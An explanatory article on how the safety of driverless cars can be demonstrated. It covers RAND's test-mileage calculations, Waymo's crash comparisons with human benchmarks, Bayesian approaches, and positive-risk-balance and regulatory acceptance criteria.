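# How safe must a driverless car be, and how can it be shown? RAND's miles argument and positive risk balance

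## How many test miles would it take to prove a driverless car safe?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving while it is switched on. Unless it can drive anywhere a person can, it works only within an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developers designed it for.

Car makers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a broken component or software that departs from its specification. But an ADS can cause a crash without any such fault. In a newer standard, ISO 21448, the international standards body ISO (2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Every part works as built, but the recognition isn't good enough. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality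 (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortfalls in specification or performance.

Some risk remains after every safety measure, and before release somebody has to decide how much of this residual risk is tolerable. That limit is the acceptance criterion. ISO's example is one accident in a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The validation target is the amount and result of testing that would show that the system meets the criterion, such as a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance* (2023) expresses the criterion as tolerable deaths, injuries or damage events per hour or mile, and the target as the hours or miles of testing required, which can be enormous even for a modest criterion.

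### The human benchmark and the test fleet

The number of test miles needed is enormous, as *Driving to Safety* showed in April 2016. In this report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless car would have to drive to prove its safety against the benchmark of human driving.

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads and 2.3 million suffered reported injuries. For every 100 million miles driven, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. Although the totals are high, these events are rare per mile. Human drivers travel about 92 million miles for each death.

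Google's driverless fleet, the best known at the time, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015. It had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries, and no deaths. Human drivers would cause about 0.014 deaths on average over that distance. No deaths would therefore be the most likely result whether the cars were as safe as human drivers or ten times as dangerous.

To turn miles into years, Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving 24 hours a day, 365 days a year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year. Assuming nonstop driving is generous, since it leaves no time for charging, repairs or software updates.

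### Driving without a single death

The easiest case is a car that never kills anyone during the test. Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the probability of getting through that mile without one. The probability of getting through n miles in a row is then Rⁿ. If F is as high as the human rate, a long run without a death becomes unlikely, and the test stops once it is unlikely enough. With C for the confidence that the tester wants,

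C = 1 − Rⁿ, and so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For C = 95% and F = 1.09 per 100 million miles, the top of the fraction is −3.0 and the bottom is −1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The result is 275 million miles, which the fleet of 100 would take 12.5 years to drive.

Here, 95% confidence means that a car as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a car that passes is safe with 95% probability. Reaching this level of confidence requires a test about three times as long as the distance in which human drivers cause one death.

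A lower confidence level requires fewer test miles. Car makers sometimes use 50% confidence for components, and at that level the formula gives 64 million miles, but a car only as safe as a human driver would then pass the test half the time. At 99% confidence, the required distance is about 420 million miles.

The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, uses the same formula to turn an acceptance criterion directly into a validation target. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard's stopping rule for driving without a hazardous event sets the distance at −ln(α) divided by the tolerated rate, where α is the accepted chance of passing a bad system. With α = 1 − C and a rate this small, the rule matches RAND's first formula.

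The rule applies only if the test routes cover the relevant hazardous situations well enough and the tester doesn't respond to a hazardous event by driving on until the average looks better. Each extension gives a bad system another chance to pass. A test can allow for a death only if the tester plans for it from the start. Kalra and Paddock's formula for any number of failures gives about 435 million miles when one death is allowed.

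### Measuring how deadly the car is

Real cars will have fatal crashes, so a tester may want to estimate the death rate itself. If x deaths occur in n miles, the estimate is x/n. Counts of rare, independent events scatter around their average by roughly the square root of the count, and so the 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96√x/n to either side. (The number 1.96 comes from the normal curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle.) Dividing by the estimate gives the relative error:

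δ = 1.96 / √x, and so x = (1.96 / δ)².

For an error of 20%, x is 96, so the test has to run until about 96 people have died. If the car's true fatality rate equals that of human drivers, that takes 96 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 8.8 billion miles, which is 400 years for the fleet. More precision takes many more miles, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. Getting within 10% takes 35 billion miles, and within 5% about 141 billion.

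A safer car needs more test miles to measure its death rate, because deaths are rarer. A car with half the human death rate would have to drive 17.6 billion miles before testers knew its rate to within 20%.

### Showing that the car is better than people

For most policy purposes, it is enough to know whether a driverless car's rate is lower than the human rate, without knowing exactly what it is. This is easier to show when the car is safer.

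The tester starts from the assumption that the car is no better than human drivers, and gives it up only if the upper end of the confidence interval falls below the human rate λ₀. Suppose the car's true rate is lower by a fraction A, so that it equals (1 − A)λ₀. Write λ₁ for this rate. In n miles the tester expects λ₁n deaths, with a scatter of √(λ₁n). The expected result clears the bar when

λ₁n + z√(λ₁n) < λ₀n, which gives n = λ₁ (z / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

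For a one-sided test at 95% confidence, z is 1.645. With A = 20%, λ₁ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is 5 billion miles, or about 225 years of driving. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calculates that the car would kill about 43 people over those miles.

Five billion miles is still not enough for a sensible test. If a car really is 20% safer than human drivers, its expected result at that distance falls exactly on the threshold for passing, so after two centuries of testing it would have only about a 50% chance of passing. Statisticians call this chance of detecting a real improvement the test's power. Kalra and Paddock call it dangerous to pass a car that is no better than human drivers, but they also regard missing a real improvement as a serious error, since it keeps a safer technology off the road while human drivers go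 on crashing.

Raising the power to 80% means adding a second factor, 0.842, to the first. The required distance becomes 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet 518 years to drive.

RAND's formula is easier to read after a substitution. Since λ₁ = (1 − A)λ₀ and λ₀ − λ₁ = Aλ₀, it becomes

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² (1 − A) / (A² λ₀),

where z₁₋α is the factor for confidence and z₁₋β the factor for power. The size of the improvement enters as a square in the denominator, so halving the improvement makes the test more than four times as long. At 10% the distance is 51 billion miles. At 5% it is 215 billion, nearly 10,000 years of driving, and Kalra and Paddock call that figure "almost ludicrous".

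Smaller safety improvements take more miles to detect because the difference in deaths must be distinguished from chance variation. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a car that is 20% safer about 99. That difference of 25 is detectable because chance typically shifts the count by only about ten. Reliably detecting a 5% improvement would require a test at least long enough for human drivers to cause 2,350 deaths and the safer car 2,233.

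The human rate λ₀ also stands in the denominator, and for injuries and crashes it is far larger. The tester needs the same 99 events against 124, but they arrive much sooner. This is how Kalra and Paddock sum up the three calculations, with the years for their fleet of 100:

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
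| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures (95% confidence) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

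The top row is unrealistic for injuries and crashes, because Google's cars had already had both. The bottom row is the useful one. A patient developer could drive enough miles to show a clear reduction in crashes, but showing a 5% reduction would take 1.2 billion miles.

The third formula gives too few miles when the car is much safer than human drivers. It relies on the normal curve, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only where the tester expects more than 30 failures. With 80% power, that condition holds only for improvements up to about 30%. For a car that is 90% safer, the formula gives 70 million miles, which cannot be right, since even a car that kills nobody needs 275 million. An exact count gives about 435 million, with one death allowed in the test. For a car that is 50% safer, the formula gives 1.1 billion miles and the exact count about 1.8 billion. Correcting these errors raises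 the number of miles required, so it doesn't make test driving any more practical as a proof of safety.

### What the numbers take for granted

Kalra and Paddock say they were looking for the smallest possible number of miles. Their main simplification is to treat the human rate as a known constant, although one year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate. Many injuries and crashes never reach the official statistics, and correcting for this would raise the human rates from 77 to 103 injuries and from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles. The human death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got better.

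The human death rate has kept changing since then. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) reports that it rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to 1.10 in 2025. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the federal estimate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02. The fall from 2021 to 2025 was 20%, as large as the improvement RAND's 500-year test is designed to detect. A car 20% safer than the drivers of 2021 would only have matched those of 2025. A test that treats the human rate as uncertain has to compare two estimates, which takes even more miles.

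The required mileage also depends on the human benchmark. RAND's rates cover all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, on all roads and in all seasons, because the calculation is about a car that can drive anywhere. Kalra and Paddock note that leaving out motorcycle deaths would lower the human rate and lengthen the test. For an ADS with a narrow ODD, the formulas stay the same, but λ₀ must be the human rate for that ODD.

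Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, the journal version of the report, added that developers will improve their cars as testing exposes faults, so the car will change during a long test. This seems to me common sense, but it is a serious problem for test mileage as evidence, because the early miles strictly belong to a different product. They also disclose in this version that Kalra's spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, and state that neither the spouse nor Google influenced the work.

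The test would be shorter if regulators accepted a car that is at worst slightly more dangerous than human drivers, though everyone expects it to be safer. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Kalra and Paddock mention it without a figure, but the algebra above gives one if A² in the denominator is replaced with (A + M)², where M is the tolerated shortfall. For a car that is really 20% safer, the distance drops from 11 billion miles to 5 billion with a tolerance of 10%, and to 2.8 billion with a tolerance of 20%. Even 2.8 billion miles would take the fleet of 100 about 130 years, and the regulator would have to publicly defend a rule that tolerates a car up to 20% deadlier than human drivers.

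Another criticism is that RAND's statistical method ignores what engineers know before the first mile. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* reworks the problem with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the miles driven. Even then, the number of miles needed to support a claim of a death rate near the human one remains "prohibitively high". Its follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), argues for combining road miles with evidence from other forms of verification. A strong prior belief shortens the test, but it has to be justified, so this approach helps only as far as the other evidence is good.

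### What Kalra and Paddock concluded

RAND found that test driving alone cannot supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries before driverless cars are released. This finding is narrower than the headline of RAND's April 12, 2016 news release, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety*.

Because test driving alone can't prove a car safe before release, Kalra and Paddock call for other methods as well: simulation, accelerated testing, mathematical models, tests of how the car behaves in set scenarios, and focused tests of hardware and software. Developers mainly took up scenario testing, which, according to *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026), has become the dominant response to the miles problem. Testers stage or simulate rare events, such as a child running into the road, rather than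 driving millions of miles until one happens. Some researchers also sample dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then adjust their estimates to account for the oversampling.

Kalra and Paddock wrote that even with these methods, it may not be possible to establish safety before the public uses the cars. They therefore proposed pilot studies as a step between testing and general sale, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also asked for adaptive regulation, meaning rules designed from the outset to change. Pilot studies would produce data, review boards would examine the data on a schedule, and the regulator would tighten or loosen the safety requirements accordingly.

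Software engineers had met the same obstacle in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that 10,000 copies of an aircraft-grade system would have to run for 114 years before one failure would be expected. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that, with no other evidence, a system that has run without failure has only an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who had taken their earlier paper to set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

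For cars, how quickly the evidence accumulates depends mostly on the size of the fleet. Eleven billion miles is out of reach in RAND's example because the fleet has only 100 cars. Ten thousand cars at the same pace would cover that distance in a little over five years, and 275 million miles in under seven weeks. But a developer gets a fleet of that size only by putting cars into service, so the best evidence about deaths arrives after the decision to release them.

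## What do the driverless miles driven since then show?

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's driverless car project, has built up this kind of evidence by running a driverless taxi service. It opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning with no human driver in the vehicle. RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would have needed more than 12 years to drive that far.

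Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The latest release, which runs through June 2026, works out as follows:

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

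The counts include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault. Three is a small number, but it is a long way from 58. The exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction in serious crashes is unlikely to be below 85%. (An exact interval comes straight from the distribution of rare events, not from the normal curve.)

The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of all their injury crashes.

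Waymo's researchers developed the method in a series of journal papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. Their peer-reviewed follow-up in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Intersection crashes between vehicles showed the largest reduction, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly.

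### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human crash rate used for comparison starts from police reports. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) first set out this method. Waymo takes the reports for the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways, where its own mileage is still small.

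It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that collides with somebody else's car is like one of those drivers, because only its own miles go into Waymo's total. Comparing it with one crash in 200 miles would make an equally safe car look twice as dangerous. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

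Crash reporting also differs between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, whereas people often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Correcting for this raises the human injury crash rate by about 47%. The estimate is national and may not suit every city, but without the correction Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

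Finally, Waymo weights the human crash rate by where in each city its cars drive. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain why this matters in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, citing work by Chen and colleagues on San Francisco. In early testing, Waymo's cars drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch they moved into denser areas, and the human crash rate for their mix of streets rose to more than 30% above that average. Waymo can't yet make the same adjustment for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

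### Why the injury result came so early

RAND's main example, a car 20% safer than human drivers, needs a test long enough for human drivers to cause about 124 events. By an exact calculation, a car 80% safer needs only the distance over which human drivers would average 6.3 events. It passes if it has two or fewer, which it has an 87% chance of doing.

The human injury rate in Waymo's comparison is also about five times RAND's. RAND counted 0.77 reported injuries per million miles on all American roads. Waymo's benchmark is higher, at 3.77 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, because it covers city streets, includes unreported crashes and counts each vehicle in a collision. At that rate, less than 2 million miles would be enough to show an 80% reduction in injury crashes. Showing the same reduction in serious injury crashes, which are much rarer at 0.21 per million miles, would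 take about 30 million miles.

None of this contradicts Kalra and Paddock, whose pessimism was mostly about deaths.

### Why deaths remain unsettled

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately. At RAND's national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even a car with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed.

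The national rate is only an illustration, though, since it includes rural highways where Waymo doesn't drive. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that the rate at which vehicles are in fatal crashes is 7.5 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. It is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, and 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as on weekdays in daylight.

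A rough local figure comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving, excluding freeways, in four of Waymo's urban areas from 2021 to 2024. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles. It is twice the national death rate partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. The distance needed for 95% confidence that the car is better than the benchmark depends on how many fatal crashes it has along the way:

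| Fatal crashes in the test | At the national rate (1.09) | At the local rate (2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million miles | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless Waymos through 2024. Waymo's count of three serious crashes through June 2026 includes any fatal ones, so at most three were fatal, unless there were others for which the company couldn't obtain a police report. Against the local benchmark, 271.3 million miles would be enough with one fatal crash and too few with two, so the result is weak evidence because a single crash could reverse it. The local benchmark is also crude, because it covers whole urban areas and all types of vehicle, and nobody has weighted it by where Waymo drives.

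*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) urges caution in using the injury record to make up for the missing data on deaths, because minor and severe crashes often have different causes. Its recommendations come from researchers at Waymo, IIHS, other companies and universities. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) found that single-vehicle crashes and collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming vehicles make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of police-reported ones.

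Waymo's record is very good on the first two groups but unclear on head-on crashes. Its cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, and that difference could easily be chance.

Waymo also points out that its cars don't speed, drink or get distracted. Speeding, drinking and distraction are among the main causes of fatal crashes. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they can't reveal kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

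Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the company's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would take about half a century to drive the 11 billion miles RAND calculated were needed to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers. But if Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, as they have cut injuries, 578 million miles would probably be enough to show it, even against the national death rate. The fleet would reach that total around the end of 2027.

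### Does the comparison hold up?

Some critics object to the benchmark because the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) called that bar "way too low". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Crash data can't determine which human drivers an ADS ought to beat, but Waymo does have one tougher comparison, from work with the reinsurer Swiss Re on insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car.

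The choice of area for the human crashes can also change the result a lot. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27, because they use uncorrected police reports and an urban area that includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only about 47% below the IIHS figure. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. The evidence that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the reduction.

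Quartz reported the complaint that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. This limits what the record covers more than it undermines the comparison with human drivers, since the human crashes come from the same cities and types of road. Waymo's current cities also get hardly any snow, so a good record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive on a mountain road in winter.

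The 271.3 million miles also cover many versions of the software. Waymo answers that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, that recent miles dominate the total, and that it evaluates each new release separately before using it. Subtracting the published March 2026 totals from the June ones gives a rough check on about 50 million recent miles. Human drivers would have had roughly 160 injury crashes over that distance and the fleet had about 30, which is much the same reduction as in the whole record, so including older software doesn't seem to make the overall result look better. The check doesn't work for serious crashes, because human drivers would have had only about eight in that quarter.

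Some of the drop in injuries must be due to empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But crashes with airbag deployment fell by the same 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

The best outside check is the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports that driverless car companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They did this instead of adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation on, they judged that 22% might have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their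 rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

The reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on just two crashes. The judgments were subjective and the mileage data still came from Waymo, but a different method gave a similar result for injuries.

No other operator has a record comparable to Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought the police might have heard about, but they couldn't compute a rate without its mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving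 Systems* (2024) gives early figures for San Francisco in which Cruise's crash rate was higher than Waymo's, but they cover only about 750,000 Cruise miles. Waymo's results can't show whether a competitor with different sensors and software is safe.

### What miles add to what engineers already know

Waymo's record bears on whether cars already on the road have been safe, whereas Kalra and Paddock, in the RAND study, asked how to justify mass operation beforehand. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, drew this distinction on a mailing list after a critic called the 400-year figure "just silly". Aviation regulators face the same difficulty. They can see afterwards that most airliners have been safe, but they must certify each new type before it has a record.

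In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Strigini and colleagues ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from evidence such as design reviews and simulation. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its design goal" and assumes the least favourable prior distribution that fits it. Engineers therefore don't have to specify a full prior distribution, which few could defend.

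Write θ for this prior confidence, ε for the death rate the engineers aimed at, p for the higher rate that they want to rule out, and c for the confidence they want at the end. If the car never kills anyone in the test, the worst case has two possibilities. Either the car only just meets its goal, with a rate of ε, or it misses the goal and its rate is just above p, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. Each mile without a death favours the first possibility slightly, and after n miles the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of about e^((p − ε)n). Setting the final odds equal to c/(1 − c) gives

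n = ln[(1 − θ)c / (θ(1 − c))] / (p − ε).

Suppose the engineers aimed for 1% of the human death rate and are 90% confident they achieved it. To become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, they need about 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If they are only 50% confident at the start, they need 273 million, so the prior evidence barely reduces the miles needed.

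Under this method, a single death can raise the total distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This happens if the assessor allows that the car might be almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. In the worst case, all of the engineers' 90% confidence is then confidence that the car is that good. A death would be so unlikely for such a car that it would be strong evidence that the car is the bad one instead.

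Ambitious claims take many miles to support, even without a death. As p approaches ε, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the required mileage grows without limit, so a small number of miles can't confirm that a car is as good as its designers intended. The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout. Strigini and his colleagues have since extended the method to cars that change, but he writes that strong claims "remain hard to prove", because confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. If the engineers in the example are wrong to be 90% confident at the start, the 69 million miles are too few.

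## What does a positive risk balance require, and better than which driver?

An ADS has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than comparable human driving. The phrase comes from an ethics commission that advised Germany's transport ministry. In 2017 the commission wrote that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Its next rule allows any remaining risk that engineers can't avoid, as long as the balance is positive. The rule doesn't give a number for the reduction or a way to add up different kinds of harm.

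### From an ethics rule to an ISO example

Eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, soon adopted the idea. Their paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), made a positive risk balance the overall goal of development. Their cars should avoid serious hazards such as collisions better than the average human driver in the same ODD. The companies accept that a car may do slightly worse than people in rare scenarios if the balance across all situations stays positive. The paper is not binding, and each company reserves the right to use its own standards.

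How safe a driverless car must be depends heavily on its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. Wood and colleagues give one fatal crash per 228 million kilometres for the United States and one per 661 million for the German Autobahn. A car that has to match drivers on the Autobahn must therefore be almost three times as safe per kilometre as one that has to match the American average.

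ISO's technical report ISO/TR 4804, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), closely follows the industry paper and offers guidance without setting requirements. Its introduction gives a positive risk balance as an aim alongside avoiding unreasonable risk. The report distinguishes leading measures, which engineers collect before deployment, from lagging measures such as crash statistics. By its definitions, leading measures indicate that the design should achieve a positive balance, and only lagging measures confirm it.

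ISO 21448, the 2022 SOTIF standard, requires the absence of unreasonable risk. It gives an accident rate only as an example of an acceptance criterion.

In April 2025, ISO replaced the technical report with a specification that does contain requirements, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*. Its contents list includes a section on defining the risk acceptance criteria, with requirements and recommendations. It lists "quantitative risk balance" separately as an "example solution", whereas the German commission had made a positive balance a condition for any licence.

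### How the weights can decide the verdict

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, a 2020 paper on release decisions, notes that people usually state the balance in terms of deaths alone, although injuries and perhaps property damage belong in it too. Adding them up requires weights. If λ is the rate of events at each level of severity and w the weight of that level, the criterion is

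Σ w(λ_human − λ_ADS) > 0,

with the sum taken over all levels. Here is an invented case, per 100 million miles:

| | Human drivers | ADS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Serious injuries | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Minor injuries | 100 | 30 | +70 |

Suppose a death has a weight of 100, a serious injury 10 and a minor injury 1. One extra death then adds −100 to the sum, six fewer serious injuries add 60, and 70 fewer minor injuries add 70. The total is +30, so the car passes. If a death has a weight of 200 instead, the total is −70 and the car fails. The result changes when the weight of a death passes 130.

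In *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019) use the factor of ten between levels but note that there is no standard way to set it. Whoever chooses the weights could therefore approve a car that kills twice as many people as human drivers do.

Weighting also doesn't solve RAND's problem with rare events, because deaths are rare and carry the most weight. Over 100 million miles, chance alone would typically shift this car's weighted total by about 143 points, nearly all of it from deaths, while the margin is only 30 points. It would take about 6 billion miles for the expected margin to meet the 95% confidence threshold. The car comes out ahead under any choice of weights only if it is better at every severity level, which nobody can yet show for Waymo's cars.

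### Limits that don't depend on a weighted balance

Railway engineers have older rules for accepting risk, and Junietz and colleagues apply three of them to automated driving.

GAMAB, from the French for "generally at least as good as", requires a new system to carry no more risk than an equivalent existing one. This requirement is nearly the same as a positive risk balance. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would pass GAMAB and fail the German rule, but no realistic test could distinguish that car from one that is very slightly safer.

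Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, about ten. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that rate. With recent German figures, the limit is about 2.5 deaths per million people per year. MEM is much stricter than a comparison with human drivers. Someone who travels 10,000 miles a year at RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles has a yearly risk of death of about 109 in a million, or 44 times the limit. To meet the limit at that mileage, a car could cause no more than 0.025 deaths per 100 million miles. By RAND's formula, showing this would take a test of 12 billion miles without a death.

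The third rule, used in Britain, is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It sets an upper limit on risk, above which nobody may run the system, and a lower one, below which nobody has to improve it. Junietz and colleagues cite an upper limit of about one death in 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk of dying on the road, and a lower limit of about one in 10 million, roughly the risk of being struck by lightning. Between the two, the developer must keep reducing the risk until further measures cost too much for what they achieve. A car ten times safer than human drivers would have a positive risk balance but could still fail ALARP because its developer left out a cheap fix.

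### Average, attentive, or competent and careful?

The main advantage of using the population average as the reference driver is that its crash rate is known. But the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and an engineer can't use it to decide what the car should do when a cyclist swerves.

Waymo therefore also uses a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). This imaginary driver is sober and always looking at the developing danger, which no real person manages all the time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests that put the ADS in urgent situations in which another road user does something surprising. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring. Waymo compares the ADS with NIEON in each scenario on whether a crash happens and how severe the injuries are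 likely to be. It then adds up the results within groups of similar scenarios, and each group has its own minimum score.

Unlike the average driver, NIEON can be run through a simulated scenario but has no crash rate, because there is too little data on how many miles such drivers travel. The choice of reference driver therefore also determines what kind of evidence a developer can offer.

Regulators mostly prefer a "competent and careful" driver as the benchmark. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, compared the rules in force in Europe. Under both UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated driving on motorways, and the EU's 2022 regulation, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level is higher than with a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. The EU regulation also gives an indicative figure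 of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, the standard is safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

German law is less consistent. Nolte and colleagues found one passage that requires only that the car add no significant danger beyond the general risk of local traffic, and another that requires evidence that the car is safer than human-driven vehicles. Other passages, read literally, forbid any danger to life, which would rule out every car on the road.

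Nobody collects crash statistics for competent and careful drivers either. UN Regulation No. 157 instead uses driver models for three types of motorway event, such as a car cutting in. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, explains that the models separate crashes the ADS is expected to avoid from those it isn't. This approach is workable on motorways, but city streets have far more types of event to model.

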